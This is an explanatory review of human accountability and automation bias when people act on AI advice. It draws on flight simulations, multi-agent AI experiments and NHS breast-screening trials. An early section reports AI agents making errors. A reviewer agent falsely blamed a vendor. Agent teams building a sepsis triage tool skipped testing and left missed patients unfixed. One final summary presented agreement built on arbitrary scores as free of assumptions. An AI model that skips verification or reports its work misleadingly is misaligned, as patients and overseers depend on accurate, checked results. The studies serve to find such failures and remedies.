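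Ma and colleagues then added an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer could publish. In 20 new runs, the reviewer completed every report and never falsely blamed the vendor. The check makes sense because it compares the claim with the primary evidence, which nobody did with Mostafavi's quotations. But with only 20 runs, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors even if the true error rate were 14 per cent. The researchers also retested only one model, and some models had never made the mistake. An audit found other operational failures in eight of the 20 runs.

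### Three risks that nobody tested

*EAIR* lists 13 risks, of which the researchers tested five. Three of the untested risks are especially relevant to a panel of AI advisers.

- Expert minority suppression is a failure to keep dissent visible during review and sign-off, so that a well-informed minority view drops out.
- False corroboration from shared provenance happens when several accounts seem to confirm one another but come from the same source, as they would if three advisers all relied on one mistyped load figure.
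- Responsibility diffusion, which the researchers also call a verification vacuum, arises when work passes between agents and none of them clearly has the duty to check it.

*EAIR* therefore does not estimate how often a synthesizer loses a correct dissent. The researchers did find something like false corroboration when they ran their auditing agent on logs from other multi-agent systems. In one log, a program had assigned arbitrary scores that determined the answer in advance. A second agent passed the answer on, and the final summary described their agreement as free of assumptions.

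Summaries may be easier to check if each claim must cite its source. When the researchers required the auditing agent to cite specific steps in the log for each finding, 80 of its 81 findings had references that led to real steps. When they simply asked the same model for free text, only 42 of 87 findings did. An organization could likewise require a synthesizer to cite the passage in each report behind every agreement or disagreement it lists. A reference to a real passage can still fail to support the claim, but the engineer could check it in seconds.

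### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a problem because others could deal with it. The study compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

In one task, the agents built a tool to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the tool had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be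 $1,445.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's tool was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's tool. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

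The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis tool on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on the news task.

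It helped to name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the improvement to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy across both tasks. Reviewers had little effect, even when told to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

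A higher score here means only that the tool caught more sepsis. A tool that treated everybody would get a perfect score but exceed the budget, so calling the single agent's choice right is a value judgment. All the models also came from one company.

### How far this applies to people

These findings apply most directly to the steps of a decision process that AI agents carry out. If a firm lets one model revise another's draft, or passes a recommendation through several agents before a person sees it, the firm has reason to expect lost caveats and unchecked handoffs. It can test for both using its own past cases.

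The three studies are much weaker evidence about the decision owner, because none of them measured how people made decisions. Ko and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues took their ideas from research on people, including Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s and John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 work on bystanders in emergencies. When models behave in a similar way, the cause may be different. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible. An employee who ignores a danger outside their task may be afraid of a manager or short of time, and a prompt won't fix either problem.

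Making all eight programmers responsible failed, and the Kansas case is a human parallel. None of the five signers in that case checked the citations, though one case can't establish a general rule.

The safety lead's success also depended on being able to inspect the whole system and change anything in it. A human decision owner may not be able to do either, as in the case of an engineer with four minutes per bridge. An organization could give an AI agent the job of checking the whole system, but a person would still have to answer for whatever the agent missed, because a council committee can't reprimand an agent.

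## Experiments on whether being held to account reduces automation bias

The prospect of a reprimand is supposed to make the engineer check more carefully. In experiments it sometimes does, but the effect depends heavily on what people expect to be held accountable for and by whom.

### What people had to justify

The best-known test is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. It used the simulated flight task described earlier, with its imperfect automated aid. One group had nothing to justify. Each of the other groups expected to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or how well they tracked the target.

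Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Answering for speed or tracking did not bring the same improvement. This makes sense, because someone who has to explain slow responses gains nothing by stopping to compare the aid's instruction with a gauge. A city that judges its engineers by how many inspection reports they clear each week is also holding them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

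The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated modern cockpit and found that making some of them accountable for how they flew had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But the researchers found that pattern only afterwards, and it may simply reflect that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots may also feel accountable on every flight, so that being questioned by an experimenter adds little. The same could be true of engineers or lawyers.

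Two later experiments used small samples of students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent, and half expected to justify their strategy. Accountability made people share more, which is different from resisting bad advice.

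Reminding people that they are responsible may have no effect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people assessed job applicants using a computerized dashboard. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors and others that the decision was their responsibility. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder did not. A reminder is a much weaker measure than an interview, because nobody asks the person any questions. Many organizations nevertheless rely on a line on the screen reminding staff that the final decision is theirs.

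Most of these results are early and involve simple automation, and few studies seem to have tested accountability with current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that appear to affect automation bias, but does not estimate the size of accountability's effect. Outside AI, the 2025 experiment *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly reduce bias in people's moral judgments.

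Some indirect evidence suggests that having a stake in the work reduces automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at who took part in experiments on the bias. Five of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three studies in which experts did something close to their real job found much weaker evidence of it, and four more found none. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, but experts also know more, which would help them even if nobody held them to account. The breast-screening readers who missed cancers with AI support were also experts doing a familiar task, although on test cases.

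### A second person at the controls

If accountability makes one person only somewhat more careful, an organization might add a second person. Skitka tested this with 144 students. 48 flew the simulated aircraft alone, and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls, and the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

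The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across both crews and individuals, the average was 1.85 of the six events missed and 3.25 of the six wrong instructions followed. Having a second person did not significantly change either figure.

Suppose someone working alone misses 31 per cent of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six). Two people watching independently would then both miss an event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or roughly 0.6 events out of six. No drop of that size appeared, although the experiment was large enough that one would very probably have shown up. The co-pilot's arithmetic may be part of the explanation, but two people who rely on the same aid are also likely to look away at the same moments.

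The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and learned about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

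Only the last group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions. No version of the training reduced omission errors. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect. Together with the hiring experiment, these results suggest that staff benefit more from learning how the aid fails than from being told to check it.

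*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier and several of the same colleagues, studied the question in professional crews. Automation bias persisted in two-person crews, and neither training nor prompts helped. Skitka notes, however, that no pilots flew alone in the NASA simulation with professional pilots, so the comparison with solo pilots depends on earlier work.

The aircrew study also replicated a finding about false memories. After a false warning of an engine fire, some pilots remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. An explanation that a decision owner gives months later may therefore be sincere but wrong, so the council committee would do better to ask for notes the engineer wrote at the time.

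### When answering to someone improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on many kinds of judgment and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly specific conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

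Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, by Tetlock and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested a theory of why. According to this theory, people who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, can take the easy course of moving towards that view. If they don't know, they have to imagine what a critic might object to, so they think harder. Once they have committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they have already said.

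All three reactions could occur in the footbridge case. If the manager is known to dislike closures, the engineer can satisfy the manager without thinking much about the bearing. If the engineer expects questions from a committee whose view nobody knows, the engineer has reason to work out what the lone dissenting adviser might have noticed. If the committee first asks for an explanation after the deck panel has given way, the engineer will probably offer the best available defence of keeping the bridge open.

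When an engineer consults a panel of AI advisers, a reviewer who remarks that two out of three advisers can't be wrong becomes an audience with known views, and the engineer can most easily please that reviewer by following the majority. It would be better for reviewers not to say which answer they favour until the engineer has decided. They also need enough standing and knowledge for the engineer to take their questions seriously. According to the review of the research that Beck quotes, people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop making an effort.

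### Answering for the process or for the result

People can be required to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss the choice between the two for intelligence analysts, who have to predict events they can't control.

Holding people accountable for results can favour the option that most of the AI advisers recommend, as an invented example shows. A procurement officer has to choose between two suppliers, A and B, and a wrong choice would cost the organization the same amount either way. Two AI advisers recommend A. The third recommends B because A has an overdue loan. The officer reads A's accounts and concludes that B has a 60 per cent chance of being the better choice.

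The organization would do best if the officer chose B. But suppose a bad result costs the officer 10 points in an annual review if they overruled the majority, and only 4 if they followed it, because "anyone would have done the same". The expected penalties are:

choosing A, with the majority = 0.60 × 4 = 2.4 points

choosing B, against the majority = 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 points

The officer is safer choosing A, although A is probably the worse supplier. With these penalties, overruling the majority is safer only when the officer is more than 71 per cent sure the majority is wrong (10 ÷ 14). The officer would therefore side with the dissenter less often than they believe the dissenter is right.

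The difference in penalties causes this, not outcome accountability by itself. If a bad result carried a 10-point penalty either way, the expected penalty would be 6 for A and 4 for B, and the officer would pick B. In practice, people who judge a bad result rarely ignore what others would have done. Tetlock and Mellers cite research on fund managers who make the same choices as other managers because they reason that nobody can fire all of them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found something similar for medical AI when they asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a patient had been harmed. If the AI system had recommended standard care, the jurors judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favorably than one who rejected it.

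Process accountability would help the procurement officer if the reviewer asked what they made of the overdue loan, because the officer couldn't answer by saying that two of the three advisers preferred A. But if the approved process is to consult three advisers and go with the majority, process accountability would make matters worse, because the officer would have to justify reading the accounts and acting on them. Tetlock and Mellers describe how process rules can turn into rituals that mainly deflect criticism.

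The experiments do not show that process accountability is reliably better than outcome accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgments in relatively simple tasks but lost its advantage in more complex ones, where the meaning of one fact depends on others. Many official decisions are complex in this way. For example, an overdue loan matters more if the supplier also has little cash. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit in either kind of task.

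Students in the 2000 flight experiment improved when they had to answer for their accuracy, which is an outcome, so the result does not fit a strict preference for process accountability. Accountability for accuracy probably helped because the gauges were always right, so students could be accurate by checking them. Outcome accountability probably works best where checking nearly always reveals the answer, as with a quotation in a legal brief. It works less well for choosing a supplier, because a careful officer can still pick one that turns out badly.

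Tetlock and Mellers argue that holding people accountable for results also gives those who take unpopular positions a chance to benefit when they turn out to be right. This would work only if the organization counted results over many decisions, since one good or bad supplier proves little. The organization would also have to watch for manipulation. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth. An officer scored on accuracy could similarly improve the score by taking the easy cases. Tetlock and Mellers favour trying mixtures of accountability for process and for results, and measuring what happens. For the procurement officer, that might mean a reviewer who asks about the evidence on each contract, plus a yearly count of how often the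 officer's overrides of the AI majority worked out.

### Sharing the responsibility with an adviser

Accountability can lose its effect if people feel that the adviser shares the responsibility. In the first flight experiment Skitka reports, students who had the automated aid rated afterwards how far it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Students who agreed more strongly had missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions. The sample was only 39 students, and because they gave their ratings at the end, the results can't show whether the feeling came before the errors. Students who knew they had relied on the aid may have agreed more strongly to excuse themselves.

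In *Taking Advice* (1997), Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer trained people to make numerical estimates from a set of clues. Participants typically moved their estimates 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards another person's, and gave some weight even to advisers with less training. They gave advice more weight when the judgments were more important, which Harvey and Fischer took as a sign that people use advice partly to share responsibility. That interpretation is reasonable, but they inferred the motive from behaviour, and people also have more reason to want a second estimate when more is at stake.

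Delegation goes further than advice because the person hands over the act itself. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the results themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report. Honesty fell to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

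The size of the last drop suggests that vagueness matters a great deal. Telling a machine to report a six when the die shows a two is plainly an order to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards "profit" can let the machine misreport the roll without telling it to. The researchers measured cheating, not feelings of responsibility, so a weaker sense of responsibility is an inference from the result. Consulting three advisers also isn't the same as delegating to them, but an engineer who tells them to "find a way to keep the bridge open" has come close to delegating, and can later truthfully say that all three recommended it. Whoever reviews the decision should therefore be able to see the prompts.

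MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that people see responsibility for racially biased outcomes as more diffuse when an AI has had input. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (October 2026) argues that teachers may feel less answerable if their school hasn't settled who checks the output. It recommends making the review and the person with authority explicit before the teacher decides. This takes little effort, but it may not be enough, since the online workers who predicted reoffending accepted responsibility and were still easily swayed.

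### Making people answer first

An organization can change the order in which people work instead of trying to change how responsible they feel. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in each to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and was wrong on about a quarter of the meals.

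One group of participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click a button to see it. These three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. The main comparison pooled the three groups, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of answering first.

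Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than people who don't, although an organization would presumably most like to help the second group.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues later tested the effect of answering first on its own, by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional reading before they saw the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a first reading did not make the work take longer, but the radiologists found the AI less useful.

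In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public made an identification, then saw AI advice and could switch. In the cases that the researchers analysed, 9.0 per cent of the public's responses and 3.9 per cent of the cadets' followed incorrect advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This looks more like people sticking to what they have already said than better judgment, as Tetlock's research would predict for anyone who has committed to a position. However, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first was the cause.

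Answering first therefore seems to make people less likely to change their minds, whether the advice is good or bad. This is useful where following a wrong recommendation is the more serious mistake, and harmful where a good adviser would often have corrected the person. An engineer who has told colleagues that a bridge is safe, for example, will find it harder to take a corroded bearing seriously. An organization can reduce this harm by keeping the first answer private and asking the decision owner to justify only the final one.

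The effort each choice requires also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, and accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many offices create this problem by requiring a written reason only from people who override the AI.

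Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference. Making the evidence easy to reach should also help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Each recommendation to the engineer could link to the page about the bearing and include a box for one sentence on what the page shows.

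## Breast screening in which a human settles disagreements with AI

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answer before anyone made a decision. At work, people usually learn it much later or never. Breast screening is unusual because the organization collects two readings of the same images, has people settle any disagreement between them, and can find out over the next three years which reading was right.

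The studies of AI in breast screening cover thousands of cases in which people had to choose whether to accept an AI's advice, under fixed rules about who decides, and few other workplaces have comparable evidence. But the studies involve one AI system among human readers, so they can't show how people respond when three chatbots disagree.

### Two readings and an arbitration

The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The NHS guidance for England, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), requires this double reading.

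If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review in which a third reader or a small panel decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged for recall, because this reduces needless recalls. Arbitrators can't find a cancer that both readers missed, since they see only cases that at least one reader flagged.

Under the guidance, anyone who arbitrates alone or leads a panel must read at least 5,000 cases a year, help make decisions in the clinics that examine recalled women, and regularly review their own results. The centre's director of screening must approve each arbitrator, document the approval, and review the arbitrator's results every year.

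If AI replaced the second reader, human arbitrators would still settle the disagreements. The bigger change would be that only one person had looked at the images when the AI system and the first reader agreed that nothing was wrong. The AI system would also give less explanation than a human reader when it recommended recall. NHS software requires a reader who recommends recall to enter a reason, but the AI system that the NHS has studied most closely only draws boxes around suspicious areas.

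### What arbitrators did with the AI system's flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016, and 45,602 women remained after exclusions. Google made the AI system and employs several of the researchers.

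The researchers ran each woman's case through two versions of the pathway, one with the two original human readings and one in which the AI system's decision replaced the second reader's. Whenever either version called for arbitration, two people from a group of 22 experienced readers looked at the images and decided together. The group settled 8,732 cases.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
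| Which cases went to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every case that either reader wanted to recall |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations with one human reader and AI | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |

The AI system performed about equally well at both centres, but arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at Centre 1 and 22 per cent at Centre 2. Centre 2 already arbitrated every case its human readers flagged, and they flagged many. At Centre 1, each AI flag that the first reader didn't share created a new disagreement.

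After arbitration, the version with AI caught 49.2 per cent of cancers, compared with 48.0 per cent for two human readers. It correctly cleared 96.8 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 96.5 per cent. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI version as "non-inferior" if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it easily met that standard. The detection rates look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that no reader had acted on at the time.

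| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Two human readers: flagged / recalled after arbitration | Human reader and AI: flagged / recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI system's advantage on the 371 cancers that surfaced later. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI system had between them flagged about 124 of these cancers, while the two human readers had flagged about 51. After arbitration, those totals fell to about 31 and 21.

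The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, 28 surfaced between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening. The arbitrators also overruled the system on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

This does not mean they should simply have deferred to the AI, because accepting every flag they rejected would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each additional cancer found. Among the women the AI version did recall, the ratio was about four to one.

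The figure of 93 also overstates how often the AI system had located the cancer. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of these women. For 36 of them, the AI system had marked only the wrong place, so it made the right recommendation for the wrong reason. For another 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. For the remaining 24, it had marked a cancer but also marked other areas or missed a further cancer.

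Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why arbitrators rejected good flags. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. Arbitrators may have seen no change since the earlier images, which they knew the AI system didn't use. They also saw no confidence score and couldn't ask the system why it had drawn a box.

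These arbitrators resisted wrong advice far better than the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment. They worked in pairs, looked at the mammograms before they saw the AI system's marks, and had trained on 100 cases that revealed its mistakes. The study can't show which of these helped. No patient's care depended on the decisions, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so arbitrators might behave differently after a year of working with it.

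### Where the saved time goes

A companion study of 115,973 women at five screening services estimated the effect on workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones:

two human readers = 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616 readings

one human reader and AI = 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983 readings

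Total reader time fell by 32 per cent, although arbitration readings rose by 60 per cent. This estimate assumes that an arbitration reading takes five times as long as an ordinary one, but the saving would disappear only if it took about 25 times as long. However, some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so such a service could save radiographers' time and still run short of arbitrators.

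Kelly and colleagues also calculated that the AI system would raise the number of cancers detected by 18 to 20 per cent, but they didn't account for how arbitrators would react to its flags. When Warren and colleagues had real people arbitrate, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which was not a significant difference. The two studies cover different sets of women, but most of the predicted gain seems to have depended on arbitrators accepting the flags. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and warn that replacing a second reader with AI may just shift effort to arbitration.

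The number of disagreements also depends on the threshold score above which the AI system recommends recall. Kelly and colleagues ran the system at 12 sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The researchers had set the threshold using images from about 2016, and both the imaging machines and the readers' habits had changed since. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the AI system's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. If its readings had counted, arbitrators would have had to deal with many false alarms during those two weeks.

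### An extra reading after the human decision

The GEMINI study used AI in the care of real patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,889 women screened around Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual, and a third settled disagreements. None of them could see the AI system's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI system recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammograms again with the system's marks visible.

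Senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases in which the AI system disagreed with the routine reading. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra step raised the total by about 10 per cent. It also led to the recall of 44 women who did not have cancer, and took roughly 120 reviews for each additional cancer found. When a recalled woman came to the clinic, a clinician told her that the AI system had picked out an area that needed checking.

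In four of the 11 cases, one of the original human readers had wanted to recall the woman but the arbitrator had decided not to, and the AI system's flag reopened the question. This is a good argument for collecting an adviser's opinion separately and keeping it hidden until the first decision is final. Under this design, the AI system also can't talk anyone out of a recall, because its opinion is used only after people have decided against one.

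The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63 per cent of the reviews. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced readers can assess and override the AI system quickly. It could also mean that some reviews were too hasty. The readers found three of the 11 cancers in these short reviews, but nobody yet knows how many cancers these reviews missed.

The extra step alone added 6 per cent to the reading workload. The researchers also simulated having the AI system replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. This would still have found the 11 extra cancers and cut human readings by 31 per cent if one person did each extra review, or by 19 per cent if three did. These reductions assume that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that no colleague would read after them.

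The study tested one AI system in one region. Some of the researchers worked for the system's maker, although the Scottish team analysed the data where the company had no access. The study also had no comparison group in which senior readers re-examined 1,345 cases chosen some other way, so some of the benefit may have come from the third look itself.

A much larger trial, EDITH, started in England in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current method (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*).

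### Whether to hide the earlier reading

A screening service can hide the first reading from the second reader, or show the reading but hide who or what produced it, and these choices have different effects.

The best evidence on hiding the first reader's decision from the second comes from human readers. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the screening of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, a second reader who goes along with the first also prevents the arbitration that would have checked the first reader's decision.

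Centres that hid the first reading from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. But first readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, and no earlier decision could have influenced them, so the centres probably differed in other ways. In Scotland, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than them. It found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but couldn't rule one out.

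Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the effect of hiding whether the first reader's marks came from an AI system or a radiologist. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them, and always saw the first reader's marks. The researchers randomly varied the source of the marks and whether the second reader knew it.

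Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew whether the first reading came from AI or a human, and in 13.6 per cent when they didn't. These figures appear to combine AI and human first readings, so they don't show that the "AI" label in particular made people more careful.

In a separate analysis comparing first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from AI. The researchers attribute this to closer scrutiny, but some of the AI system's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms about large benign calcifications (calcium deposits) but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8 per cent against 85.0), because its first readings contained more false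 alarms.

Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had correctly marked. In six of the 13 cases, they didn't know that the marks came from AI, so distrust of AI can't fully explain the dismissals. The study was small, had a far higher proportion of cancers than normal screening and gave readers no earlier mammograms for comparison, so its percentages won't carry over to a real screening service.

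These results support hiding the content of the first reading until the second reader has recorded an opinion, then showing the arbitrator both the content and its source. An arbitrator who knows that a flag came from AI can allow for the AI's usual weaknesses. No study has compared this whole sequence with the alternatives, but GEMINI's readers worked in roughly this order. So did those in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), who saw the AI results only at the meeting where they settled the case.

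Arbitrators may also discount good advice because they know its source. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. Panels recalled 14.2 per cent of the women whom only a radiologist had flagged and 4.6 per cent of those whom only the AI system had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 22 per cent of those flagged only by AI had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those flagged only by a radiologist. That is about ten cancers for every 1,000 women flagged only by AI and five for every 1,000 flagged only by a radiologist.

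The panels may have been too sceptical of the AI system, or they may have been right to dismiss all but its most convincing flags. Either would produce a high share of cancers among the women they recalled. Researchers can tell which is true only by following the later health of the women the panels didn't recall.

### How follow-up shows whether a dissent was right

The NHS can check a decision not to recall because it keeps track of the women afterwards. They come back for another mammogram in three years, and screening services trace the cancers that doctors diagnose in the meantime, known as interval cancers. Warren and colleagues could therefore count how many of the AI system's rejected flags were right:

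share of overruled flags that were right = 93 ÷ (93 + 2,307) = 3.9 per cent

Across all the women in the study, 1.6 per cent had cancer within 39 months, so the 3.9 per cent rate among women whose flags the arbitrators rejected still indicated a higher risk. But that rate is far below the 20 per cent among women recalled in the AI version, which suggests that the arbitrators were mostly rejecting the weaker flags. An organization that records its advisers' dissents could make the same two comparisons. It should also check whether the reasons for each dissent were right, as Warren and colleagues did with the location of each cancer. If an adviser warns about a corroded bearing and the bridge later fails because of a flood, the adviser should get no credit for the warning.

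A dissent can turn out to be right even if the person who overruled it acted reasonably. The NHS guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024) deals with this by having at least two reviewers independently examine the old mammograms before they see the images taken at diagnosis. If they all agree that the cancer was obvious, they class the original reading as unsatisfactory. The service then has a legal duty of candour, which means it must be open with the patient and formally apologise. If the reviewers disagree, or think the signs are clear only with hindsight, they treat the case as a chance to learn.

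According to the guidance, about 3 in every 1,000 women screened develop an interval cancer. In about 7 per cent of these cases, most readers would have spotted the cancer on the earlier mammogram. That is roughly one serious miss for every 5,000 women. A reader with the minimum annual workload might therefore be involved in one a year, and might not hear about it for up to three years. Even in this programme, readers can't learn much from their own worst mistakes alone, so they also review other people's cases and compare their recall and detection rates with their peers'. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* reports that screening units vary in how they classify the cancers they review.

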